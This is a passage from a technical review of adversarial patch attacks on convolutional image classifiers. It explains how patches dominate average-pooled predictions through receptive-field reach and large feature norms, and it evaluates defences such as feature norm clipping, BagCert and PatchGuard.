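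| Dataset | Wrong local predictions, no patch | Wrong local predictions, with patch | Rise (percentage points) | Wrong global predictions, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.9% | 84.4% | 24.5 | 99.9% |
| ImageNette | 15.3% | 56.4% | 41.1 | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 27.0% | 67.0% | 40.0 | 95.5% |

On ImageNet, the rise equals about 12 of the 49 locations, or eight times the patch's area. On ImageNette, it equals about 20 locations. The patch changes the network's output well beyond the locations it covers.

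The rise was smaller on ImageNet because 60% of its locations were already wrong without the patch, and those locations can't add to the rise. As a share of the locations that were right at first, the net loss was 61% on ImageNet, 49% on ImageNette and 55% on CIFAR-10. The rise also leaves out locations where the patch changes one wrong class to another, so the 12 locations are better read as a minimum for the number affected.

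In the unpatched ImageNette photographs, the predicted class was correct at about 85% of locations, which is probably more than the share of the photograph that the object usually fills. Some of these correct predictions must come from the background, such as the sky around a parachute. But wide receptive fields also let the object affect predictions at locations outside its outline, and a patch affects predictions outside its own area in the same way.

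Unlike Brown, Xiang and colleagues optimised a new patch for each photograph, accepted any wrong class as a success, and kept the best result from five random positions, so a universal patch of the same size would probably change fewer predictions. They also did not test a grey square as a control, so at some locations the prediction may have changed because the patch hid part of the object. The 99.9% presumably includes photographs that ResNet-50 misclassifies without a patch, which for torchvision's version is about 24% of ImageNet's validation set.

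Xiang and colleagues attribute the high rate of wrong global predictions partly to the large number of wrong local ones. The ImageNet row suggests that the number alone can't be the reason, because 60% of local predictions were wrong even without a patch, yet the network classifies about three quarters of photographs correctly. Wrong local predictions do little harm if they are weak or scattered over many classes, because the right class can still have the highest average. To change the result, the patch has to make the same wrong class score highest at the affected locations, or score very high at a few of them. The table doesn't distinguish these possibilities, but Xiang and colleagues did find unusually large scores for the wrong class at some locations.

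### Wide reach and uneven influence

Almost every location in ResNet-50's final map can respond to a patch anywhere in the photograph, even though a patch's effect is supposed to stay concentrated near it. Xiang and colleagues reconcile these findings in a footnote. They point out that a patch can lie inside a location's receptive field without corrupting its feature, because a patch far from the centre of the field has very limited influence.

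Kim's measurements allow an estimate of how concentrated a patch's influence is. A convolution uses the same weights everywhere, so the curve that describes how pixels at different distances affect one location also describes, roughly, how one pixel affects locations at different distances. For a patch in the middle of the photograph, the nearest nine locations would receive about 36% of its total influence on the map, and the nearest 25 about 74%. A patch's influence on a ResNet-50 is therefore uneven, but it spreads well beyond the nearest locations.

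This estimate fits the count of local predictions fairly well. Twelve locations cover the same area as a disc with a radius of about 63 pixels, which is almost exactly one standard deviation of the measured field. The close match is partly luck, since the count depends on how many locations were already wrong and the estimate assumes small changes. A strong enough patch could flip the prediction at a distant location despite its low sensitivity. Still, by both methods, a patch of this size appears to substantially affect perhaps a quarter to a half of the map.

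If a patch's influence falls with distance, its position should matter, and it should matter more for small patches. Kimhi and colleagues provide some evidence of this. When they shrank their patch from 50 pixels to 25, ResNet-50's error rate at random positions fell from 39% to 19%, but the share of photographs with an error in at least one position fell only from 84% to 79%. The smaller patch could still cause errors in most photographs, but at fewer positions. This is consistent with concentrated influence but doesn't prove it. Occlusion would produce a similar pattern, because a small square has to cover exactly the right detail to hide it.

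Position also affects a patch's total influence on the final map. For a patch in the corner, much of the bell curve falls outside the photograph, so by the same rough estimate, its total influence in ResNet-50 is less than half that of a central patch. An attacker who can't choose the position therefore needs a patch strong enough to work from the corner.

VGG-16 helps test how much a patch's wide reach contributes to its control of the prediction. A 39-pixel patch in the corner of a photograph can affect at most 81 of the 196 locations in VGG-16's last feature map. If patches worked mainly by corrupting features all over the map, VGG-16 should resist them better than ResNet-50, which has a wider receptive field. Dutta and Zhang's patches fooled both networks almost every time, so their tests give no sign that the narrower field protected VGG-16. However, those patches covered 14% of the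 image, so they could reach more of the map than a 39-pixel patch. VGG-16 also has fully connected layers where ResNet-50 uses averaging, and those layers may have weaknesses of their own.

Reach therefore explains only part of a patch's dominance. It allows the patch to affect more locations than its area suggests and to weaken the evidence for the true class at some of them. It doesn't explain how the changed locations outweigh those that still favour the true class.

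### Networks with larger kernels

Many recent convolutional networks use much wider kernels than ResNet's, partly to enlarge the effective field. By the variance formula, with equal weights, one kernel 11 pixels wide has a variance of 10, the same as fifteen 3-pixel kernels in a row. The fifteen layers would add 30 pixels to the theoretical field, while the single layer adds 10. Large kernels thus bring the effective field closer in size to the theoretical one, and a patch affects distant locations more strongly relative to near ones.

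Wang (2025) argues in *UniConvNet* that very large kernels also disturb the Gaussian shape of the effective receptive field. The network combines kernels 7, 9 and 11 pixels wide to match the effective receptive field of existing large-kernel networks while keeping influence highest at the centre. Its largest version reaches 88.4% accuracy on ImageNet. Such a design would extend a patch's reach without making all locations equally sensitive to the patch.

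A wider theoretical receptive field doesn't guarantee a wider effective one. *Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series* (2026) gives an example from outside image classification, a model that predicts a whole function from scattered observations. The model can in principle connect every input to every output, but its effective field stayed local after training. Kernel size alone doesn't determine the effective field of a large-kernel classifier either, so it has to be measured.

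Whether a wider effective field makes a network more vulnerable to patches is harder to predict. A patch would affect more locations, which should help the attacker, but each location would also respond to more of the surrounding scene, which could dilute the patch's share of its feature vector. Other kinds of robustness tests don't settle the question. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (2024) compared large-kernel networks with ordinary convolutional networks and vision transformers on six ImageNet datasets, and found the large-kernel networks about as robust as the transformers, or even more so. One of its experiments tested occlusion, but a network that classifies well when part of the image is hidden may still be easy to mislead with an added patch. Matching a transformer's robustness is also weak evidence of resistance to patches, since a transformer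 can fail completely under Brown's attack. A direct test would optimise a separate universal patch for each of several networks that differ only in kernel size, and count how often each network predicts the target class.

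## How large feature vectors outweigh the scene in average pooling

Even if a patch substantially affects half of ResNet-50's final feature map, the other half responds mainly to the scene. The patch can still determine the prediction because ResNet-50 averages the map's 49 feature vectors and classifies the result, and a long vector moves an average more than a short one.

### Dividing a logit among locations

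Let $f_{ij}$ be the feature vector in row $i$ and column $j$ of the final map. The logit of class $k$ is then

$$z_k = w_k \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j} f_{ij}\Big) + b_k = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j} w_k \cdot f_{ij} + b_k$$

The term $w_k \cdot f_{ij}$ is the local logit of class $k$ at that location, without the constant $b_k$. The class logit is the mean of the 49 local logits plus $b_k$. Because averaging and the final layer are both linear, the network would get the same result if it classified each location first and then averaged the scores. Xiang and colleagues include $b_k$ in every local logit, which doesn't change the class logit.

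This equality defines each location's share of a logit, which gives a way to measure arithmetical dominance. The share belongs to a location in the feature map rather than to the block of pixels beneath it, because each feature vector also depends on pixels far outside that block. The equality doesn't extend to probabilities because softmax isn't linear, so the average of the 49 local probabilities generally differs from the network's final probability.

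Only the difference between two classes determines which of them ranks higher. For a target class $t$ and a true class $y$, that difference is

$$z_t - z_y = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j} (w_t - w_y)\cdot f_{ij} + b_t - b_y$$

A location with a score of 200 for both "toaster" and "banana" doesn't affect the difference between their final scores. To have a large effect on that difference, a feature vector has to be long and point towards one class and away from the other.

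The architecture doesn't limit the length of a feature vector. ResNet-50's final features come out of a ReLU, which has no upper bound. Pixel values have a limited range, so each trained network has some largest possible response, but the design doesn't keep that maximum low. If each location instead counted as one vote for its highest-scoring class, a patch that controlled twelve locations could gain at most twelve votes, however strongly the network responded to it.

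### A worked example

Suppose that 20 of the 49 locations respond to a banana, each with a local logit of 12 for "banana", and that all other local logits and both constants are zero. The logit for "banana" is then (20 × 12)/49, or about 4.9.

If a patch controls some of the other 29 locations without changing the banana's 20, "toaster" overtakes "banana" once the local logits for "toaster" add up to more than 240. The patch can reach that total with a very large logit at one location or moderate logits at several.

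| Locations the patch controls | "Toaster" score needed at each for a tie | Score needed at each for 99% against "banana" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 465 |
| 4 | 60 | 116 |
| 12 | 20 | 39 |

The last column follows from softmax. If only two classes matter and the target leads by a gap $g$, its probability is $1/(1+e^{-g})$. A gap of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88%, 3 gives 95%, and 4.6 gives 99%. To widen the gap by 1, the patch must add 49 to its total, or about 4 at each of twelve locations. With twelve locations, a local score of 20 makes the two classes about equally likely, and a score of 39 raises the target's probability to about 99%, while the banana's score stays the same.

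The example leaves out the other 998 classes, which would receive some of the probability unless their logits were well below the leader's. It also requires higher scores from the patch than are often necessary. If five of the patch's twelve locations had been among the banana's 20, and the patch erased the evidence there, the banana's total would fall to 180 and each of the twelve would need a score of only 15.

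### Large local scores in real networks

Xiang and colleagues plotted the local logits of ResNet-50 on patched ImageNet photographs for the true class and the wrong class the patch promoted. They found that patches tend to create extremely large local logits for the wrong class, and they saw the same pattern on ImageNette and CIFAR-10.

Because nearly all the attacks succeeded, the wrong class had to have the higher average, and therefore higher scores at some locations. The size of the scores is more informative, since a patch could in principle win with small gains at many locations. But the plot includes only values above 20, so it shows that very large scores occur, not what share of the locations have them. The patches were also image-specific, which makes the plot only indirect evidence about universal patches.

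ResNet-50 doesn't seem to need very large local logits to recognise ordinary images. When Xiang and colleagues limited every local logit to between 0 and 15 on unpatched CIFAR-10 images, its accuracy fell only from 97.0% to 96.7%. With the same limit, BagNet-17's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 73.3%. BagNet-17 is a variant of ResNet-50 in which each final feature depends on only 17 by 17 pixels. The images had been enlarged sixfold, so that region covers about three by three pixels of the original.

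Xiang and colleagues suggest that most such tiny squares contain too little to recognise, so the few that do identify the class need large logits to dominate the global prediction. If that is right, a few locations can outweigh the rest even without an attack. A network that averages its features can learn to produce large local values where useful evidence is rare, and a patch exploits the same averaging.

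### Feature norms at the patch

In *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021) placed universal patches covering 5% of the image, about 50 by 50 pixels, at random positions in ImageNet photographs and recorded the feature norms inside ResNet-50. The longest vector in the final feature map was clearly longer in patched photographs than in clean ones. The patch's effect was largest at its centre and fell off with distance roughly like a bell curve.

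To express the size of this change, they defined a ratio

$$R = \frac{\max_{i,j} \lVert \hat f_{ij} - f_{ij} \rVert}{\operatorname{mean}_{i,j} \lVert f_{ij} \rVert}$$

where $f_{ij}$ is the feature vector in the clean photograph and $\hat f_{ij}$ is the vector at the same location after the patch is added. The numerator is the length of the largest change, and the denominator is the average length of a clean vector. A ratio of 3 means that, at the most affected location, the patch changes the features by three times the length of a typical vector. Yu and colleagues measured it at the end of each of ResNet-50's four stages.

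| Output of | Grid | Average ratio $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 56×56 | 1.05 |
| Stage 2 | 28×28 | 1.80 |
| Stage 3 | 14×14 | 2.98 |
| Stage 4 | 7×7 | 3.39 |

Pasting an ordinary picture fragment into the photograph would also change the features. If the fragment replaced one vector of average length with another, the change could be at most √2, or about 1.4, times that length, because vectors with no negative entries can't point more than 90 degrees apart. Such a swap could therefore account for the ratio of 1.05 after the first stage, but 3.39 is far too large. The patch seems to enter the network with features of ordinary strength and to gain its advantage as later layers respond to them more and more strongly.

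Part of the rise may come from a difference in method. The finer maps in the earlier layers are less smooth, so Yu and colleagues replaced the maximum there with the average change at the centre of the patch. An average can't exceed the maximum, so the early ratios are somewhat low compared with the last one. Yu and colleagues also compared patched photographs with clean ones, not with photographs of an ordinary object of the same size. A real toaster might also produce vectors well above the average length, so a control like the one in Brown's experiments would show how much of the 3.39 is peculiar to optimised patches.

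More recent detection work also suggests that patches stand out inside the network. *SpaNN* (2025) converts a network's feature maps into several black-and-white saliency maps and detects patches from how the highlighted locations cluster. It reports a detection accuracy of at least 96.64% for image classification, regardless of the number of patches. This is better evidence that patches are conspicuous than for any particular ratio of feature-vector lengths, because a detector can work even if the patch's vectors aren't the longest.

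### Why a successful patch should need large features

Yu and colleagues also tried to derive how large the ratio has to be. Write the patched feature vector as $f_{ij} + d_{ij}$, where $d_{ij}$ is the change caused by the patch. The attack succeeds if the target's logit exceeds the true class's logit:

$$\frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j}\big(w_t\cdot f_{ij} + w_t\cdot d_{ij} - w_y\cdot f_{ij} - w_y\cdot d_{ij}\big) + b_t - b_y > 0$$

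They drop $w_t\cdot f_{ij}$, on the grounds that a clean photograph of one class should contain little evidence for an unrelated target, and they ignore the constants as small. The condition becomes

$$\sum_{i,j}(w_t - w_y)\cdot d_{ij} > \sum_{i,j} w_y\cdot f_{ij}$$

The left side is the patch's total push from the true class towards the target, and the right side is the scene's total support for the true class.

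The next step replaces each product with lengths and angles. Yu and colleagues assume that the target's weight vector is no longer than the true class's, which lets them cancel the weights' length from both sides:

$$\sum_{i,j}\lVert d_{ij}\rVert\big(\cos(d_{ij},w_t)-\cos(d_{ij},w_y)\big) > \sum_{i,j}\lVert f_{ij}\rVert\cos(f_{ij},w_y)$$

They then set the cosines to the largest values they could take. On the right, the cosine is at most 1, when every clean vector points exactly along the true class's weights. On the left, they assume that the two classes' weight vectors are at right angles. The difference between the cosines is then at most √2, which it reaches when the change points halfway between "towards the target" and "directly away from the true class". The condition is now simply

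$$\sqrt{2}\,\sum_{i,j}\lVert d_{ij}\rVert > \sum_{i,j}\lVert f_{ij}\rVert$$

So the average change over the map has to exceed about 0.71 times the average clean length.

This condition concerns the average change, whereas $R$ concerns the largest one. To connect them, let $g_{ij}$ describe how the change is distributed over the map, with a value of 1 at the most affected location and less elsewhere. Then

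$$R > \frac{49}{\sqrt{2}\,\sum_{i,j} g_{ij}}$$

If the patch changed a single location, the sum would be 1 and $R$ would have to exceed 34.6. If it changed all 49 equally, the sum would be 49 and $R$ would have to exceed only 0.71. A more concentrated change needs a larger peak, so Yu and colleagues expect unusually large norms only from localised perturbations. Faint noise over the whole image doesn't need a large peak because it can change every location a little.

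The distribution $g_{ij}$ comes from the bell curve of the effective receptive field. Adding the patch changes a feature by exactly its average gradient along a straight path from the clean image to the patched one, multiplied by the change in the pixels. Yu and colleagues replace this average gradient with the effective receptive field, which is an average over ordinary images. They measured the field's radius as 71 pixels and obtained a lower bound of 2.2 for $R$. The actual ratio exceeded this bound in 99.2% of the photographs they tested.

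The bound of 2.2 implies that the sum of $g_{ij}$ is about 16, so the patch's total effect equals that of about 16 locations changed at full strength. Multiplying 16 by the measured average ratio of 3.39 gives about 54, compared with 49 for the clean map. By this rough estimate, the changes the patch causes have about the same total length as all the scene's feature vectors together.

Real universal patches thus seem much closer to the last row of the worked example than to the first, in that they rely on a cluster of locations at a few times the normal strength rather than one location at an extremely high strength. A patch can determine the prediction even when its total strength only equals the scene's, because the optimiser can align the patch's vectors with one class, while the scene's vectors point in many directions. Xiang's group also counted many wrong local predictions in unpatched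 photographs, which suggests that a scene's vectors rarely all favour the true class.

### How much weight the derivation can bear

The assumption of near-orthogonal class weights is reasonable for most pairs of classes. The final layer has 2,048 dimensions, enough for 1,000 weight vectors at right angles to one another, and Yu and colleagues state that common networks come close to this. Similar classes are probably an exception. If the cosine between the two weight vectors were 0.5, the limit of √2 would fall to 1 and the bound would rise from 2.2 to about 3.1. "Toaster" resembles few of the animal classes that make up much of ImageNet, but a higher bound might apply to a patch that changed the prediction from one dog breed to another.

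Setting both cosines to their upper limits is harder to justify, because the two choices shift the result in opposite directions. If the patch is imperfectly aligned, its vectors must be longer than the formula predicts. Clean features that are imperfectly aligned with the true class are easier to outweigh, so the patch's vectors can be shorter. The bound would be 1.1 if the scene's cosine averaged 0.5 and the patch were perfectly aligned, but 4.4 if the scene were perfectly aligned and the patch reached only half of √2. The result of 2.2 is right only if both fall short of their limits in about the same proportion. Yu and colleagues concede that neither limit is usually reachable and defend the choice by its agreement with their measurements. A guaranteed lower bound would have to use the smallest cosine that the scene could have.

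Two of the smaller simplifications also fail for some photographs. Yu and colleagues used "toaster" as the target for ImageNet, and some true classes presumably have shorter weight vectors than "toaster" does, although an attacker can choose a target with a short one. A kitchen scene might also already contain real evidence for a toaster, so a smaller change would be enough.

The averaged gradient is a further approximation. The straight path between the two images passes through pictures in which the patch is partly transparent, unlike the ordinary images used to measure the effective field. The attacker has also optimised the patch to provoke an unusually strong response. However, the formula uses only the shape of the gradient's profile, because its overall size cancels out, and the measured changes had roughly the predicted shape.

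That shape depends on where the patch lies. With the 71-pixel radius as the standard deviation, the same formula gives a bound of about 1.4 for a patch at the centre of the map and about 3.2 for one in the corner, where much of the bell curve falls outside the image. The single value of 2.2 is therefore an average over positions. It would have been more precise to compare each photograph with the bound for its own patch position, since the theory predicts that corner patches need a higher peak.

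The derivation also assumes that the patch causes nearly the same change in every scene. Yu and colleagues base this assumption on Zhang's finding that images act like noise to universal perturbations. The assumption doesn't hold for a patch optimised for one photograph, so the bound is of little use for such patches. Yu and colleagues found that limiting feature norms helps against these patches too, though somewhat less, but they don't explain why.

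For these reasons, the bound is an estimate rather than a theorem, which the 0.8% of photographs that violated it would have refuted. The success rate of 99.2% is weaker support than it sounds, because a lower bound can hold simply by being low. A bound of 1 would have held at least as often. However, the average ratio of 3.39 is not far above 2.2, which suggests that the estimate is about the right size. The result supports the general argument, that a localised patch needs unusually large features to dominate an average, better than it supports the exact number.

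Yu and colleagues extend the argument to earlier layers by asking what input could have produced a given output. For a single channel in one dimension, they show that reversing a convolution spreads a signal only a short way, typically about the width of the kernel. A concentrated peak after a layer therefore suggests one before it. Their analysis omits nonlinearities and the mixing of channels, and they conclude only that earlier features "may" also be large. The ratios they measured at each stage are better evidence for this.

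### Average pooling as a protection against faint noise

Other researchers have found that average pooling makes networks more robust, which seems to contradict the claim that it lets patches take over. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, studied how strongly a network's output responds to tiny changes in its pixels. Standard random initialisation gives a neuron with $n$ inputs weights of a typical size around $1/\sqrt{n}$, whereas averaging gives each input a weight of exactly $1/n$. For 49 inputs, these are 1/7 and 1/49. They proved that a newly initialised network with pooling layers that average over $a_1, \dots, a_m$ values has gradients smaller by a factor of

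$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{a_1 a_2 \cdots a_m}}$$

Smaller gradients mean that a faint perturbation has less effect.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the theorem on CIFAR-10 by training 20 networks with each of three ways of shrinking the feature maps, which were average pooling, max pooling and strided convolutions. All had similar accuracy, and the networks with average pooling were the most robust to faint perturbations, though less so than the theorem predicted. After training, their gradients were about ten times as large as at initialisation. The experiment varied only the pooling between convolutions, and every network kept a final average before the classifier, so it can't show the effect of that final average, which is where a patch's large feature vectors can outweigh the scene.

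Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers*, studied the final pooling layer directly. They assume that random noise changes the value at each of $N$ locations by an amount between $a$ and $b$, that the changes are independent, and that they average to zero. The probability that the pooled value changes by $\gamma$ or more is then at most

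$$2\exp\left(-\frac{2N\gamma^2}{(b-a)^2}\right)$$

Suppose that no local change exceeds 1 in either direction and that a pooled change of 0.5 would matter. The probability of a pooled change that large is at most 27% for a 4×4 map and 0.07% for an 8×8 map. The bound is lower for the larger map because positive and negative changes cancel more completely when there are more of them.

Xu and colleagues then compared pooling methods in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using networks trained to resist faint perturbations. They varied the strides to change the size of the final feature map and measured accuracy under an attack that could change each pixel by up to 8 levels out of 255.

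| Final map | Accuracy under attack, average pooling | Accuracy under attack, max pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 49.1% | 47.3% |
| 4×4 | 53.5% | 53.3% |
| 8×8 | 55.4% | 52.9% |
| 16×16 | 55.0% | 50.2% |

Average pooling did better at every size, but by only 0.2 percentage points for the standard 4×4 map and at most 4.8 points at any size. This advantage is much smaller than the bound might suggest, probably because an attacker's noise isn't random. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that adversarial changes add up where random ones would cancel. The attacker optimises the noise to push many locations in the same direction, and averaging can't cancel such changes.

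Neither group tested patches, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues deliberately limited their study to imperceptible perturbations. Their findings are still compatible with a patch's dominance. Averaging divides each local change by the number of locations, which protects well when every change is small but can leave a large effect when one change is very large. If noise changes each of 49 locations by 1 in a random direction, the average typically changes by about 1/7. If a patch changes one location by 240, the average changes by 4.9.

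The bound from Xu and colleagues fails for the same reason. If a patch can shift the average by $\gamma$ through one location alone, the range $b-a$ must be at least $49\gamma$, and the formula gives a value of at least $2e^{-2/49}$, or about 1.92. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the bound then rules nothing out. Faint noise keeps the range small, but a patch's optimised pattern can make it very large.

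Average pooling can therefore reduce a network's sensitivity to each local response and still allow a patch to dominate. In the worked example, a network that used each class's highest local logit instead of the average would switch to "toaster" once one location scored above 12. Averaging raises that threshold to 240 for a single location, but only to 20 per location for a patch that affects twelve.

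## What happens when features are clipped, masked or kept local

If a patch takes over a prediction because its influence spreads through the feature map and its feature vectors are unusually long, then limiting either the spread or the length should make the network harder to fool. Several defences do this, so testing them also tests the explanation. The test is informative only if it uses an adaptive attack, in which the attacker optimises the patch against the defended network itself, because patches often fail on networks they weren't made for.

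### Shortening the longest feature vectors

To limit magnitude, Yu and colleagues added a layer that performs feature norm clipping. The layer computes the mean length of the vectors in a feature map and shortens any vector longer than a set multiple $\alpha$ of that mean:

$$g_{ij} = \frac{f_{ij}}{\lVert f_{ij}\rVert}\,\min\big(\lVert f_{ij}\rVert,\ \alpha\,\operatorname{mean}_{i,j}\lVert f_{ij}\rVert\big)$$

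Clipping shortens vectors that exceed the limit without changing their direction, and leaves shorter vectors unchanged. The clipping layer has no trainable weights. Yu's group added one after every residual block, then passed the training images through the network again to update its normalisation statistics.

Suppose 48 of the 49 vectors have length 1 and one has length 10. The mean length is 1.18, so with $\alpha = 1.1$ the layer cuts the long vector to 1.30. Clipping works less well on a cluster of long vectors, because the cluster raises the mean. If twelve vectors have length 3 and the other 37 have length 1, the limit is 1.64, and the cluster's share of the total length falls only from 49% to 35%. A single clipping layer at the end might therefore do too little. Clipping after every block can stop the patch's advantage from building up through the network. Yu and colleagues found that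 robust accuracy, the share of patched images that a network classifies correctly, fell when they used too few clipping layers and too high a limit.

The tests used universal "toaster" patches, optimised by Brown's method against three clipped ImageNet networks. On ResNet-50, patches optimised with Karmon's objective gave almost the same result.

| Network | Clean accuracy, unclipped | Clean accuracy, clipped | Robust accuracy, unclipped | Robust accuracy, clipped |
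|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 73.3% | 0.3% | 59.6% |
| Inception v3 | 77.9% | 74.3% | 0.4% | 59.6% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 71.6% | 65.5% | 4.7% | 49.5% |

Clipping recovered more than three quarters of the accuracy that ResNet-50 had lost to the patch. Yu and colleagues also tested a defence that smooths the parts of an image where pixel values change abruptly, on the assumption that patches contain unusually many such changes. With smoothing, ResNet-50's robust accuracy under an adaptive attack was only 1.0%. Attackers can evidently make patches that survive smoothing, but they have much more trouble when the network limits the length of its feature vectors.

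A test of patch shape also supports the explanation, though the effect is small. A long, narrow patch influences more of the map, so it should need less extreme vectors, and clipping should weaken it less. With $\alpha = 1.0$, robust accuracy was 58.3% for square patches, 58.1% for patches twice as wide as high, and 55.4% for patches four times as wide as high.

### The errors that clipping leaves

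Even with clipping, the patch lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by 13.7 percentage points. Some of the added errors may occur because the patch hides the object, but Yu's group didn't test this with a grey square. Others probably occur because clipping doesn't change the direction of the patch's vectors, so they can all still point towards "toaster".

One photograph that the clipped network still misclassified was labelled "chocolate sauce". Yu and colleagues suggest that the sauce's faint texture produced short feature vectors. Clipping shortens the patch's vectors but doesn't lengthen the sauce's, so the patch can still have the larger effect. The researchers didn't count how many of the errors fit this description. Clipping was also less effective against patches optimised to work at any position in a single photograph, with robust accuracy of 50.6%.

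The recovery is strong evidence that long vectors help the patch dominate the prediction, but clipping has other effects too. It shortens long vectors in ordinary photographs, which is probably why clean accuracy fell. It also makes the attacker's optimisation harder, because lengthening a vector that is already above the limit has almost no effect on the output, so the gradients that guide the attack become smaller. The attacker may then fail to find a good patch even if one exists, so 59.6% is an upper limit on accuracy under the best possible patch. A more specific experiment would shorten only the vectors around the patch, then shorten the same number elsewhere, and compare the results.

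*Improving Adversarial Robustness Against Universal Patch Attacks Through Feature Norm Suppressing* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, develops the method further. The accompanying code, *FNS* by jschenthu, has three variants. One appears to be the original cut-off, and the other two, judging by their script names, shrink long vectors with an exponential rule and a Gaussian rule. The code also extends the tests to object detection, with patches covering 8% of the image. It lists no accuracies, so it doesn't show whether the new rules reduce the remaining errors.

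### Networks with small receptive fields

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, built BagNet by replacing many of ResNet-50's 3×3 convolutions with 1×1 convolutions, so that each final feature depends on a square only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The network still averages its features and applies a linear classifier, so it adds up the evidence from many small squares without using their arrangement.

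The network was built to make classification easier to explain, and it was surprisingly accurate. With squares 33 pixels wide, the correct class was among its five highest-scoring classes for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With squares 17 pixels wide, this fell to 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular in 2012.

A small receptive field greatly reduces the share of locations in the final feature map that a patch can affect. A 32×32-pixel patch covers about 2% of a 224×224-pixel photograph. It can affect at most 36 of the 676 locations in BagNet-17's final map, but nearly all 49 in ResNet-50's.

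Limiting a patch's reach doesn't by itself protect an average. Suppose the true class leads the target by an average of $g$ over the whole map. The patch has to remove a total lead of $676g$ using only 36 locations, so it must shift the difference between the two classes by about $19g$ at each one. That is a much larger shift than it would need if it could affect the whole map, but nothing in BagNet's design prevents it.

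Local features make a patch's effect more independent of the scene. If no receptive field contains both of two changes to an image, their effects on a BagNet's logits add up. Brendel and Bethge give the example of five unconnected wheels, which would provide more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle. A patch also adds the same score whatever the rest of the photograph shows, except where a receptive field crosses the patch's edge.

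Ordinary networks share this property to some extent. Brendel and Bethge replaced a grid of separate squares with their average colour, first one at a time and then all together, and checked whether the separate changes in the logit predicted the combined change. In VGG-16, parts of the image more than 30 pixels apart interacted little. Interactions were stronger in deeper, more accurate networks. Weak interactions between distant parts may help explain why universal patches work in so many scenes, although Brendel and Bethge removed evidence and didn't test how a scene combines with strong evidence added to it.

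### Limiting the score at each location

Clipped BagNet, a defence from 2020, limits both reach and magnitude. As Xiang and colleagues describe it, the defence passes each local logit $u$ through the function

$$\tanh(0.05u - 1)$$

whose value always lies between −1 and 1. A local logit of 40 becomes 0.76, and one of 400 becomes almost exactly 1, so a tenfold increase gains less than a quarter of a point.

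This limit makes a proof possible. At each affected location, a patch can at worst give the true class −1 and another class 1, a difference of 2. If a patch can affect $k$ locations, the true class is safe if it leads every other class by more than $2k$ at the remaining locations. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which such a proof shows that no patch of a stated size can change the correct prediction. The proof covers any pattern at any position, so no adaptive attack within those limits can push accuracy below the certified figure.

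With BagNet-17 and a patch covering 2% of the image, a prediction can be certified only if the true class leads by more than 72 in total across the 640 unaffected locations. This lead is hard to reach on ImageNet, where many small squares contain little evidence for any class. Clipped BagNet certified only 7.1% of ImageNet photographs, with a clean accuracy of 49.5%.

BagCert, which Metzen and Yatsura (2021) introduced in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, sets a stricter limit by rounding every local score to 0 or 1. The network is also trained to make predictions that can be certified. A patch's influence then depends only on how many locations it affects, because extreme values are no longer possible. The network certified 22.9% of ImageNet photographs against patches covering 2% of the image. On CIFAR-10, it reached 86% clean accuracy and 60% certified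 accuracy against patches of 5 by 5 pixels.

Metzen and Yatsura also attacked their networks, and the results help show how pessimistic the proofs are. The patches typically reversed the scores in the middle of the area they could affect but had much more difficulty near its edge, as expected if a patch has little influence on features whose receptive fields it barely touches. The certificate assumes that the attacker fully controls all of these locations. The best receptive field size also seemed to be slightly larger for accuracy under attack than for certified accuracy, so certified results alone may exaggerate the benefit of making receptive fields very small.

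### Removing the region with the most evidence

Xiang and colleagues' defence, PatchGuard, deletes suspiciously strong evidence instead of limiting it. Its method, robust masking, starts with the local logits of a BagNet and sets negative ones to zero. It then slides a window, as large as the area a patch could affect, across each class's map of logits and deletes the ones at the position where their sum is highest. It predicts the class with the highest remaining total.

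The proof depends on a dilemma for the attacker. Let $t$ be a wrong class's total outside the area the patch affects, $e$ the total that the patch creates inside it, and $e'$ the total in the window that the defence deletes. The class keeps

$$t + e - e'$$

The defence always deletes the strongest window, so $e'$ is at least as large as $e$, and the class can't end up with more than $t$. In a made-up example, "toaster" has 30 points outside the patch, including 8 from one natural window. If the patch adds 500 points, the defence deletes those and leaves 30. If the patch adds only 5, the defence deletes the natural window's 8 instead and leaves 27.

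The true class also loses evidence, because the patch can erase whatever it covers and the defence then deletes that class's strongest remaining window. PatchGuard certifies a photograph only if the true class's remaining evidence exceeds the limit $t$ of every other class for every possible patch position.

| Dataset and patch size | Clipped BagNet, clean | Clipped BagNet, certified | PatchGuard, clean | PatchGuard, certified |
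|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1% | 49.5% | 13.4% | 55.1% | 32.3% |
| ImageNet, 2% | 49.5% | 7.1% | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| ImageNet, 3% | 49.5% | 3.1% | 54.1% | 19.7% |
| ImageNette, 2% | 94.9% | 60.9% | 95.0% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.4% | 84.2% | 9.3% | 83.9% | 47.3% |

Masking accounts for only part of the improvement, because Xiang's group also trained their network to do well on the certificate. Their test of the masking threshold better isolates the effect of masking. Going from no masking to constant masking raised BagNet-17's certified accuracy against 2% patches on ImageNette from 0% to 86.7%, while its clean accuracy fell from 95.5% to 95.0%. The certified accuracy was 0% without masking because the local scores have no upper limit, so the proof can't rule out a successful patch. This doesn't mean that the researchers found such a patch for every image.

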